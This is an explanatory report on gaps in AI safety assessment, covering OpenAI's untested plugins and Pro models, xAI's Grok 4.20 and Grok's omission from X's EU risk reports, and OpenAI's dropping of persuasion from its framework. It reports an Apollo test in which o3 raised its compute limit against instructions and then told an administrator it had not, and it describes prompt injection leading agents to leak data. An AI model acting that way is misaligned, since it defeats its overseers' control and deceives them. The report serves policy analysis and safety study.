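The government changed course in May 2025 and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. The new deal committed Boeing to about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Forkner's earlier acquittal had shown that this could happen.

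O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025, although he did not think it was in the public interest. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety, but believed he had no authority to reject it. Some families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026.

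## OpenAI's plugins, deep research and Pro models: capabilities added to an assessed model

Since 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has repeatedly released features that extend what an AI model can do, such as tools for acting on the internet or a setting that uses much more computation for each answer. Its published tests have not always covered the model with these features added.

OpenAI advertised its new features, whereas Boeing's training reviewers did not know that MCAS could act at low speed. When OpenAI published no separate tests of a feature, it mostly assumed that its tests of the underlying model were enough.

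### What tools and repeated attempts add

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces an answer. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts at a task, and it can make a large difference. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its model o3, without web access, correctly answered 54 per cent of SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored 95 per cent with a browser.

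Repeated attempts also help. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in five has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The user benefits only if a person or program can identify the successful attempt, which is easy in a hacking exercise where success reveals a secret code but harder with an open question.

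The gain is usually smaller than the formula suggests, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. The model solved 66.7 per cent on a single attempt and 90.5 per cent with five, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If all the tasks had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted more than 99 per cent. The older GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent with five attempts, about as well as GPT-5.5 did with one, although the margins of error were wide.

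Tools also create new risks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them instead of the user's. A model that can read web pages may come across such instructions, and it may leak private information if it can also open the user's files or send messages.

Testing the model alone therefore shows only the minimum that the whole system can do. OpenAI's system cards describe its capability results as a lower bound because other scaffolding might bring out more capability.

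### GPT-4, plugins and image input

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card that covered risks such as disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and help with weapons. The card also described some experiments with tools. In one, an outside tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search and several chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a chemical compound. In another, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, let early versions run code and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

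Nine days later OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as travel booking and grocery delivery, along with a web browser and a tool for running code. The GPT-4 card had discussed the risks of connecting the model to other systems, but it had not assessed these products, and OpenAI did not publish a card for them. Instead, in a safety section of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent e-mails. It described some safeguards and gave access to a small group of users first.

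OpenAI handled image input differently. GPT-4 could already interpret images in March 2023, but at first OpenAI offered this only through its partner Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. When OpenAI began to give image input to ChatGPT subscribers in September 2023, it published a separate card covering risks specific to images, such as identifying a stranger from a photograph.

OpenAI postponed both image input and its assessment, so most users did not get the feature before the card existed. It tested plugins somewhat and restricted access to them, but the public had only a short description of the results. The tests may have been adequate, but outsiders could not judge that from the announcement.

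### Deep research and its late card

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3 that it had trained for browsing, so the feature came with a new model as well as new tools. The table gives the release dates and the testing described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI released | Testing beforehand |
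|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research, for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan | Safety tests, tests for severe risks and an internal review, with extra work on privacy and malicious web pages |
| 25 February 2025 | The system card, and deep research for subscribers to cheaper plans and organisations | Further human and automated testing "for select risks" |

The tests did cover the added capability. OpenAI measured severe risks with and without browsing and wrote new tests for prompt injection. In one of these, an attacker used images to make the model put a random location in its answer. The attack worked in 18.5 per cent of cases on a version without the final safety measures and in 2.6 per cent on the released version, though each figure comes from fewer than 40 cases. OpenAI also rated deep research as medium risk in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that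 rating. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could then release a model under its safety framework.

OpenAI says it assessed deep research before the first release, but customers used the product for 23 days before the system card appeared. The delay prevented outsiders from checking the release decision while the first customers were using the product, though it did not deprive OpenAI's own decision-makers of information.

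Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it still had none on 9 April. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, and it published a card later in April.

### ChatGPT agent: the model and its tools together

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and connect to a user's accounts, such as Google Drive. OpenAI published its system card on 17 July, the day it announced the product.

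The card assessed the model with its tools. In a challenge set of misleading web pages, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions 95 per cent of the time when it used the visual browser. It resisted only 67 per cent of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it elsewhere, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier OpenAI browsing product based on o3. These tests excluded the monitors and filters that OpenAI had added around the model.

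OpenAI could then choose safeguards for the product as a whole. It turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not extract it, and restricted what the terminal could download. When the agent accessed an e-mail or bank account, the user had to watch it work. OpenAI also treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level and described the decision as a precaution.

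Evaluators who test the full system to see what a user can achieve with it still need to test the model alone to see how well it reasons. An agent with a browser may find the answers to a benchmark online, so a high score may show only that it can search. OpenAI therefore left browsing results out of some of its comparisons.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and the accidental biology test

OpenAI's Pro models are slower, more expensive versions for difficult tasks. On 5 March 2026, the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The only system card it published with the release was for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Parv Mahajan and a co-author in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art). They found no public safety tests of Pro. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested it internally, but said they would bet that any such tests were less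 thorough than those in the Thinking card.

They compared OpenAI's published scores for Pro with those of the leading models from Google and Anthropic, another AI developer.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), no tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
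| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

Pro led on four of the five, though its lead on GPQA Diamond was negligible. The companies also gave their models different tools, so the results with tools and on BrowseComp are less comparable. Based on these scores, Mahajan and the co-author expected that Pro would also be the strongest available model on biology tests relevant to weapons. But the table compares Pro with rival models and omits GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model OpenAI had assessed, so it doesn't show how much capability Pro added.

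They had noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another company's model, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to run LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills. Claude ran the tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3 per cent on interpreting scientific figures, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for an official result to check this against and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

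OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. Their best guess was that for about two months it was the strongest model in the world on biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. They still thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also applied to Pro. They worried more that researchers would underestimate what the best available systems could do.

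After readers commented, Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post. Others had already criticised the gap, which dated back at least to OpenAI's release of o3-pro in June 2025. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with scaffolding and extra computation rather than a separate model, so the "model" in their title should have been a "system". They kept their recommendations because OpenAI charged much more for Pro and promoted it as more capable.

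### Why OpenAI relied on tests of the base model

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI had described the Pro version as GPT-5 Thinking with "parallel test time compute", meaning the system works on a question along several lines at once. Because the underlying model was the same, OpenAI regarded the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking as "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat those tests.

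OpenAI made an exception for biology. GPT-5 Thinking was close to the High threshold, and OpenAI acknowledged that Pro's extra computation could raise some scores, so it ran its biology tests on Pro too. It also applied the High safeguards to both versions. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem and had a rule to test Pro separately when the difference might affect a decision about risk.

A reader commenting on the post about GPT-5.4 Pro gave another argument for this approach. Customers can build their own scaffolding around the base model. For example, they could ask it the same question many times and have another model choose the best answer, which would come fairly close to Pro. A responsible developer must therefore make sure the base model is safe even with other people's scaffolding. If it has done that properly, its own scaffolding should not create a new danger.

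This argument works only if the tests of the base model included scaffolding about as strong as Pro's. OpenAI says it tries various kinds of scaffolding when it tests for severe risks, but it concedes in its "lower bound" warning that others might achieve more. Pro also gives the extra performance to people who lack the skill to build such a system, which matters because OpenAI defines High capability in biology partly by how much a model could help a novice.

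In August 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the GPT-5 card should have focused on Pro. He wanted OpenAI to run every severe-risk test on Pro alone unless time was short. The case for this is that these tests are meant to find the most a system can do, so a developer should start with its strongest version.

The proxy argument is probably stronger for refusals than for capabilities. The same training teaches both versions which requests to refuse, and extra attempts at an answer should have little effect on that. But customers pay for Pro because it does better on hard tasks, and the tests for severe risks also measure performance on hard tasks.

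### Pro versions of GPT-5.5 and the multi-agent mode of GPT-5.6

OpenAI explicitly covered GPT-5.5 Pro in its April 2026 card. As before, it generally used the base model's results as proxies, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards.

Some of those separate results show why the proxy can fail:

- On questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80 per cent that a group of experts achieved together, if refusals are left out. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67 per cent. OpenAI mentioned this in the text but left it out of the chart.
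- On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 per cent and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26 per cent. The Pro setting added about five times as much as the move to a new model.
- On a test of breaking into web applications, OpenAI reported that both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better than earlier models.

None of this changed OpenAI's conclusions. It already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and it had decided beforehand to investigate the biochemistry result only if the score rose by 30 points. GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, so OpenAI did not give them to Pro. This is reasonable, since the test could not measure any further improvement.

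Mowshowitz accepted the approach this time, writing in *GPT 5.5*, his review of the GPT-5.5 card, that using the base model as a proxy was fine in most cases. The biochemistry scores support a narrower version of his earlier demand, that OpenAI should run Pro on any test hard enough for extra computation to matter.

The same question arises with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI gave it two ways to use more computation. The "max" setting gives the model more time to reason. The "ultra" mode runs four agents in parallel by default, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes it as going "beyond the capabilities of a single agent". OpenAI says the extra agents give stronger results, and it published charts comparing four agents with one on web research, security and programming tasks.

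OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It runs other safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest settings because most people use them. Each choice suits its purpose, but "maximum reasoning effort" seems to mean the max setting, and a result for one agent at that setting would not be an upper bound for four agents in ultra mode.

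### Grok 4.20: one agent tested for dangerous capabilities

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, offers Grok 4.20 in a single-agent and a multi-agent mode. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company credits the model's "multi-agent capabilities" as part of the reason for its strong benchmark results. It also states that it tested the single-agent mode unless it says otherwise.

The card gives results for both modes on refusals in chat, attempts to get round those refusals, flattery and overconfidence. The differences were mostly small. For example, one way of getting round the refusals worked 2 per cent of the time on the multi-agent mode and 1 per cent on the single-agent mode. But the multi-agent mode was noticeably worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, with a calibration error of 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the single-agent mode.

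xAI reported only single-agent results for tests in which the model acts with tools, and for all its tests of dangerous capabilities. The single agent scored 54 per cent on a test of practical virology, where human experts scored 22 per cent, and completed 53 per cent of a set of hacking challenges. xAI concluded from the hacking result that Grok 4.20 did not go beyond what other leading models could do, and so did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks. But several agents working together might score higher, and hacking challenges are a natural place to expect this because an agent can tell when it has succeeded.

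xAI did explain one omission. Its honesty test requires changes to the model's basic instructions, which would interfere with the instructions that the separate agents receive. It gave no such reason for the biology and hacking tests. The card at least tells readers which mode each result describes, which Mahajan and the co-author could not find for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Motive and feasibility

The documents found do not show that OpenAI left Pro out of its published tests to protect a release, or that xAI left out its multi-agent mode for that reason. OpenAI published a technical reason for its approach seven months before GPT-5.4 Pro, and made an exception when a result might matter. Not repeating the tests also saved OpenAI time, as it would any company, but that does not show why OpenAI made the choice.

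OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.4 Pro before release. It had already run Pro on several benchmarks for the announcement, and it ran biology tests on the Pro versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cost would have been small for a company of its size, although a full set of tests would have taken longer on Pro than on the base model.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for outsiders. Mahajan and a co-author suggested that an existing organisation assign one to three people to run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a proper card. This would have produced public results for GPT-5.4 Pro soon after its release. But an outside team can usually test only the public version, which may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave British and American government testers a version that refused less often, so they could measure more of the model's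 capabilities.

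## Grok on X: an AI feature missing from the platform's risk reports

xAI's chatbot Grok is available inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Elon Musk controls both companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images, which then spread on X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and X had written three of these assessments. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a potential risk.

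The main approval was the companies' own decision to launch Grok on X, as with most AI systems. But the law required a risk assessment, and the European Commission can investigate a platform that neglects this duty. xAI publishes model cards for Grok, but testing the model does not cover how its images spread on a social network.

### Two duties under the Digital Services Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put X in this category in April 2023. X must therefore carry out a systemic risk assessment every year and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. In its third report, dated August 2025, X (2025) sets out the four areas of risk:

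- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The assessment must cover risks from the design or functioning of the service, from its "related systems", including algorithmic systems, and from the way people use it. The recommender system, which chooses the posts a user sees, is clearly a related system, but it is less clear whether a chatbot from a sister company is.

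The Act also requires an extra assessment before a platform launches a function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The platform must send this "ad hoc" report to the Commission before the launch, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It does not have to wait for the Commission's consent.

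The extra assessment closes a gap in the timetable. X's yearly reports describe the service as it was around 30 June, so if X launched a risky function in July, the next yearly report would not cover it until almost a year later.

### How X's reports treat generative AI

X's first report, from 2023, covers a period before xAI released Grok in November of that year. The criticism therefore applies to the second and third reports.

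X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024) says that all the company's products go through safety checks before launch. It also describes a process for assessing functions likely to have a critical impact. The 2025 report repeats both statements, but neither report's description of the process names a product that went through it.

X lists posts, live audio and video, user groups and Community Notes (corrections written by users) as examples of its features, but not Grok. It discusses generative AI in the report as a development outside the platform. X wrote that wider use of these tools and new models made it more likely that somebody would create illegal content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform".

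X applies the same rules to AI-generated posts as to any others. This is sensible for a site that receives images from elsewhere, since a moderator often cannot tell how somebody made an image. But a platform that offers an image tool can also stop that tool from making the image. X's passages on AI-generated content cover finding and removing posts, but not limits on X's own tool.

X had already dealt with this kind of harm in early 2024, when AI-generated sexual images of a famous singer spread on the platform. X said its staff removed images, suspended accounts and temporarily blocked searches for her name, then clarified how moderators should apply the rules to such fakes and improved automated detection. X did not say that Grok had made the images, but the incident showed, well before the second report, what could happen if a social network gave its users a similar tool.

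### The "low" rating for child abuse material

X first estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be without safeguards, which gives the inherent risk. It then grades its safeguards, which it calls controls, and combines that grade with the inherent risk to get the residual risk. The table shows four results from the 2025 report. "Managed" controls are stronger than "defined" ones.

| Risk | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
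|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Public security | High | Defined | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |

Vergnolle finds the low rating for child abuse material hard to reconcile with what happened on the platform. That rating refers only to the residual risk, and X rated the inherent risk high. But the residual risk depends on how strong the controls are, and X did not examine Grok's safeguards in its report.

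Many of the controls work best on images that already exist. X compares uploaded images with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated image has no match until somebody finds it and adds its hash to the list. X also uses other scanning tools, keyword searches and human reviewers, so it has some means of finding new material. The published list of controls includes none on what an AI tool will produce.

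Under X's own method, a wider assessment could have raised the residual risk rating for child abuse material. If X had decided that Grok weakened the controls from managed to defined, the rating would have been medium, as it was for public security. If X had also decided that Grok raised the inherent risk to critical, the rating would have been high, as it was for terrorist content. X uses these ratings to set its priorities, and it put child abuse material in the lowest of three tiers. A higher rating would have made it harder for X to justify doing without safeguards, though it would not have created any by itself.

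Vergnolle also argues that X views the protection of minors too narrowly, because it mostly considers users' ages and children's access to the platform. In 2025 X counted 381,592 logged-in users under 18 in the EU, or 0.6 per cent of the total. It rated the scale of harm to minors as moderate because children were not its main audience. But a child can appear in an altered photograph without having an account. X does assess child abuse images separately, which answers part of this criticism.

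### The altered photographs

Users could have Grok alter a photograph with a few words. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then circulated on X. Her figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. "At least" is too strong, because the group estimated the total from a sample of Grok's images and the true number could be higher or lower.

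The European Commission referred more cautiously to manipulated sexual images that "may amount to child sexual abuse material". Whether an image is illegal can depend on what it shows and on national law. This affects how many of the images are illegal, but not the conclusion that the harm was serious and widespread.

Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The comparison is rough, because X also had moderators who reviewed posts whatever their origin, but it suggests that few people were working to stop harmful images before they reached those moderators. Lawsuits contain further accusations, including that xAI failed to build standard safeguards.

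X has a partial defence, because its third report describes the service at around 30 June 2025 and the scandal began late that year. If X added the photo-altering function after June, the report could not have assessed it, but X would then have had to consider the function under the duty that applies before a launch. The timing also does not explain why the reports omit Grok altogether, since the chatbot was available on X during the periods that both later reports covered.

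### Whether Grok belongs in X's assessment

The Act's wording allows at least three readings:

- **Grok is part of X.** People call on it without leaving the platform, and its images can go straight into public posts. To a user, it is one of X's features.
- **Grok is a related system.** xAI develops the model, but X has connected it to the platform. The Act expressly includes algorithmic systems, and nothing in the phrase "related systems" requires X to own or develop them.
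- **Grok is another company's service.** xAI also offers it outside X, through its own website and app. X's reports cover the "designated service" of X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X in the EU. On this reading, xAI is responsible for the chatbot and X for what people post.

Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She does not say which variant belongs in which category, which matters because the argument is much weaker for a version used entirely outside X.

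The case for treating Grok as separate resembles the independent utility test for construction projects, because Grok can work without X and X worked for years without Grok. The duty to assess related systems might also be hard to limit in practice. If every outside product connected to a platform counted as a related system, X might have to assess camera apps and payment services it does not control.

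This argument works better for Grok as a whole than for the functions inside X. A button or command that alters a photograph on X has no use without X. X can also remove the function, restrict who uses it or refuse to publish the results. The Canadian court in the Trans Mountain case gave weight to similar influence, because the pipeline company could refuse to load tankers it did not own. A platform has less influence over a camera app someone uses before uploading a picture, so including Grok would not necessarily mean including every outside tool.

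X has to assess how people use the platform, including to post Grok's images, even if Grok is a separate service. In that case, X could treat these images like AI images from any other source and concentrate on removing them. If Grok is part of X or a related system, the assessment must also cover how the tool works and what it refuses to do. Grok's legal status therefore largely decides whether X has to consider preventing the images or only removing them.

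X described the scope of its reports in general terms and did not make the separate-service argument in them. Vergnolle accuses platforms of choosing "arbitrarily" which services to include. She also argues that Grok's developers removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. Even if she is right about the safeguards, that does not explain why the reports omit Grok. The documents do not show that X left Grok out to protect its launch. X may have considered Grok another company's responsibility, or nobody may have raised the question.

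X could have assessed Grok by August 2024. The chatbot had been available for months, X already had a scoring method, and the incident with the singer's images had given its staff direct evidence of the danger. They could have asked what would happen if Grok produced sexual images of real people, even though they could not have predicted every later function.

### An audit that did not test the risk assessment

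The Digital Services Act requires an independent auditor to check a very large platform's compliance at least once a year. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by the accounting firm BDO, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and gives an overall opinion of "negative". BDO did not test X's risk assessments, so the opinion is not a judgment on them.

The Commission had already opened formal proceedings against X on 10 of the 75 requirements in the audit, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. BDO said it did not have enough information about the Commission's reasons or criteria to design suitable tests. The rules did not allow a neutral overall grade, so BDO gave a negative opinion.

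Without those 10 requirements, BDO's overall conclusion would have been "positive with comments". BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of the others. For the remaining 14, X had no occasion to use its procedures during the period, so BDO checked only their design.

BDO had some reason for caution, because a regulator with more evidence might soon have contradicted its findings. But an auditor can test a company's work without knowing what the regulator will decide. BDO's approach left the risk assessment without an independent check precisely because the Commission doubted X's compliance. If auditors keep doing this, a slow investigation could remove that check for several years.

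A full audit might still have missed Grok. BDO treated X as responsible for deciding which obligations applied and interpreting them, so it might have accepted X's view of what belonged to the service. BDO also warned that risk assessments often describe a single point in time and may not account for new or unprecedented events. That limitation is real, but sexual deepfakes had already appeared on X by the start of the audit period.

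### The Commission's investigation and the new ban

The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission, it will examine whether X met its obligations to:

- "diligently assess and mitigate" the systemic risks from deploying Grok's functions on the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being
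- carry out an ad hoc risk assessment of those Grok functions that have a critical impact on X's risk profile, and send the report to the Commission before launching them.

Both questions concern Grok's functions on X, so the Commission can pursue them without deciding the legal status of every version of the chatbot. It may still have to explain why X's duties cover those functions, especially if X argues that xAI provides them.

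The yearly reports cannot show whether X assessed Grok before launch. They are published summaries, while a platform sends its ad hoc report to the Commission, so X could have made an assessment without mentioning it in a yearly report. If X made none, the case may depend on whether the company should have expected a critical impact. The risk is easier to see after the scandal, but X's experience in early 2024 makes it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

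The Commission also extended an investigation it had begun in December 2023 into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. It said in January 2026 that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", but opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. She wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly and to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will. She also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly.

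An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked, took effect the same week. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

One clear advantage of the ban in a case like Grok's is that a regulator can act against a forbidden tool without having to decide whether it is part of a platform or show that somebody wrote a poor risk assessment. But the ban covers only one kind of harm. If a platform adds an AI function that spreads false information about an election, for example, the regulator will again have to decide whether that function belongs in the platform's assessment.

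## OpenAI and Anthropic safety frameworks: persuasion, insiders and internal use

X left Grok out of its risk reports one year at a time. An AI developer can remove a subject from all its later assessments at once by editing its safety framework, because those assessments take their list of severe risks from the framework.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. A month later Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that one of its security standards had to cover. Both companies have also published less about models they are training, testing or using internally than about models they release. Between July and September 2026 both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from these settings.

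### How a framework sets the scope

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names a few "tracked categories" of dangerous capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold. Before a release the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests in every category and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

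A capability outside the tracked categories has no threshold, so a bad result does not automatically lead to more safeguards or a delay. OpenAI can still test for it and publish what it finds. Removing a category ends the duties attached to it for every later model, until OpenAI changes the framework again. By contrast, the regulator's definition in the Trans Mountain case affected one pipeline, and a court could overturn it.

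In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They describe most such risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it. Developers have good reasons to revise a framework as they learn which tests work, and a framework that tracked every imaginable harm would be hard to apply.

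### Persuasion before and after April 2025

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which defined it as "risks related to convincing people to change their beliefs" or to act on them. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost. It set four levels:

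- **Low:** the model is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower, so a high rating for persuasion alone would have blocked a model unless safeguards brought the rating down. In February 2025, OpenAI gave deep research a medium rating for persuasion, the highest that allowed release.

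The second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, rearranged the categories.

| Subject in the 2023 framework | Status from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
| AI that improves itself (formerly part of "model autonomy") | Tracked |
| AI that copies itself or acts alone for long periods (formerly part of "model autonomy") | Research category |
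| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

For a research category, OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It did not keep persuasion even as a research category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, addresses persuasion in a single bullet point, saying that its risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework".

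### OpenAI's reason and its other controls

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or at the same cost without advanced AI.
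5. The harm is felt immediately, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. Measurement is unlikely to be the problem, since OpenAI had already been rating its models for persuasion. The definition of severe harm is a more obvious obstacle. Using a model to swing an election may do great damage without killing thousands of people or reaching the financial threshold, so a test based on deaths and money excludes most political harm. The 2023 framework had the same financial threshold but used the wording severe harm to "many individuals", which left more room to include political harm.

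The fifth criterion is also hard for persuasion to meet, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. Whether the harm is net new is more debatable. People have always tried to persuade each other, but a change in the cost of persuasion counts under the net-new criterion, and OpenAI used that change to argue for tracking persuasion in 2023.

OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and it pointed to several other controls. Its rules for model behaviour forbid manipulating political views, and its terms restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It investigates misuse, including covert influence campaigns, and continues to study how persuasive its models are. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated media.

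Tests before release can measure how persuasive a model is, but only monitoring can show that somebody is using it to run a campaign. However, none of these controls sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's monitoring may also miss someone who copies a persuasive text out of ChatGPT and posts it elsewhere.

Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, described it more neutrally as a change of approach, saying OpenAI might treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or cover it in its existing guidelines. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. The new text still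 calls for tests with fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The old category had also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Deception reappeared in a research category on models that undermine their own safeguards, and social engineering reappeared in the research category on long-range autonomy.

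OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework, rated the models in three categories, which did not include persuasion. It also reported results on deception, which was not a tracked category either, from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for it. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was instructed not to change the limit on its computing budget. It raised the limit anyway, then told an administrator that it had kept to the original one. OpenAI published this finding but had no deception threshold to compare it with.

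### Evidence that AI can out-persuade experts

The evidence on persuasion grew stronger after OpenAI dropped the category. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. That roughly matches the "medium" level on OpenAI's old scale.

In June, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important evidence because people can say in a survey that they have changed their minds without acting on it.

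The results exceed the 2023 framework's description of Medium, which referred to ordinary writing and conversation partners. They do not show that the models reached High, because a debate champion has less influence than a country-wide political force, and giving money is different from changing one's vote. But under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to decide whether models this persuasive were still Medium, and it could not have released them if it decided they were not. From April 2025, it no longer had to make that decision.

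OpenAI publicly explained why it dropped persuasion, and the documents do not show that it did so to protect a release. It already had tests and a scale, so it could have kept assessing persuasion. The levels were crude, and OpenAI had called its thresholds speculative in 2023, but it could have kept persuasion as a research category while it improved them.

### Anthropic's insider threats

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. It intends level 3, or ASL-3, to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

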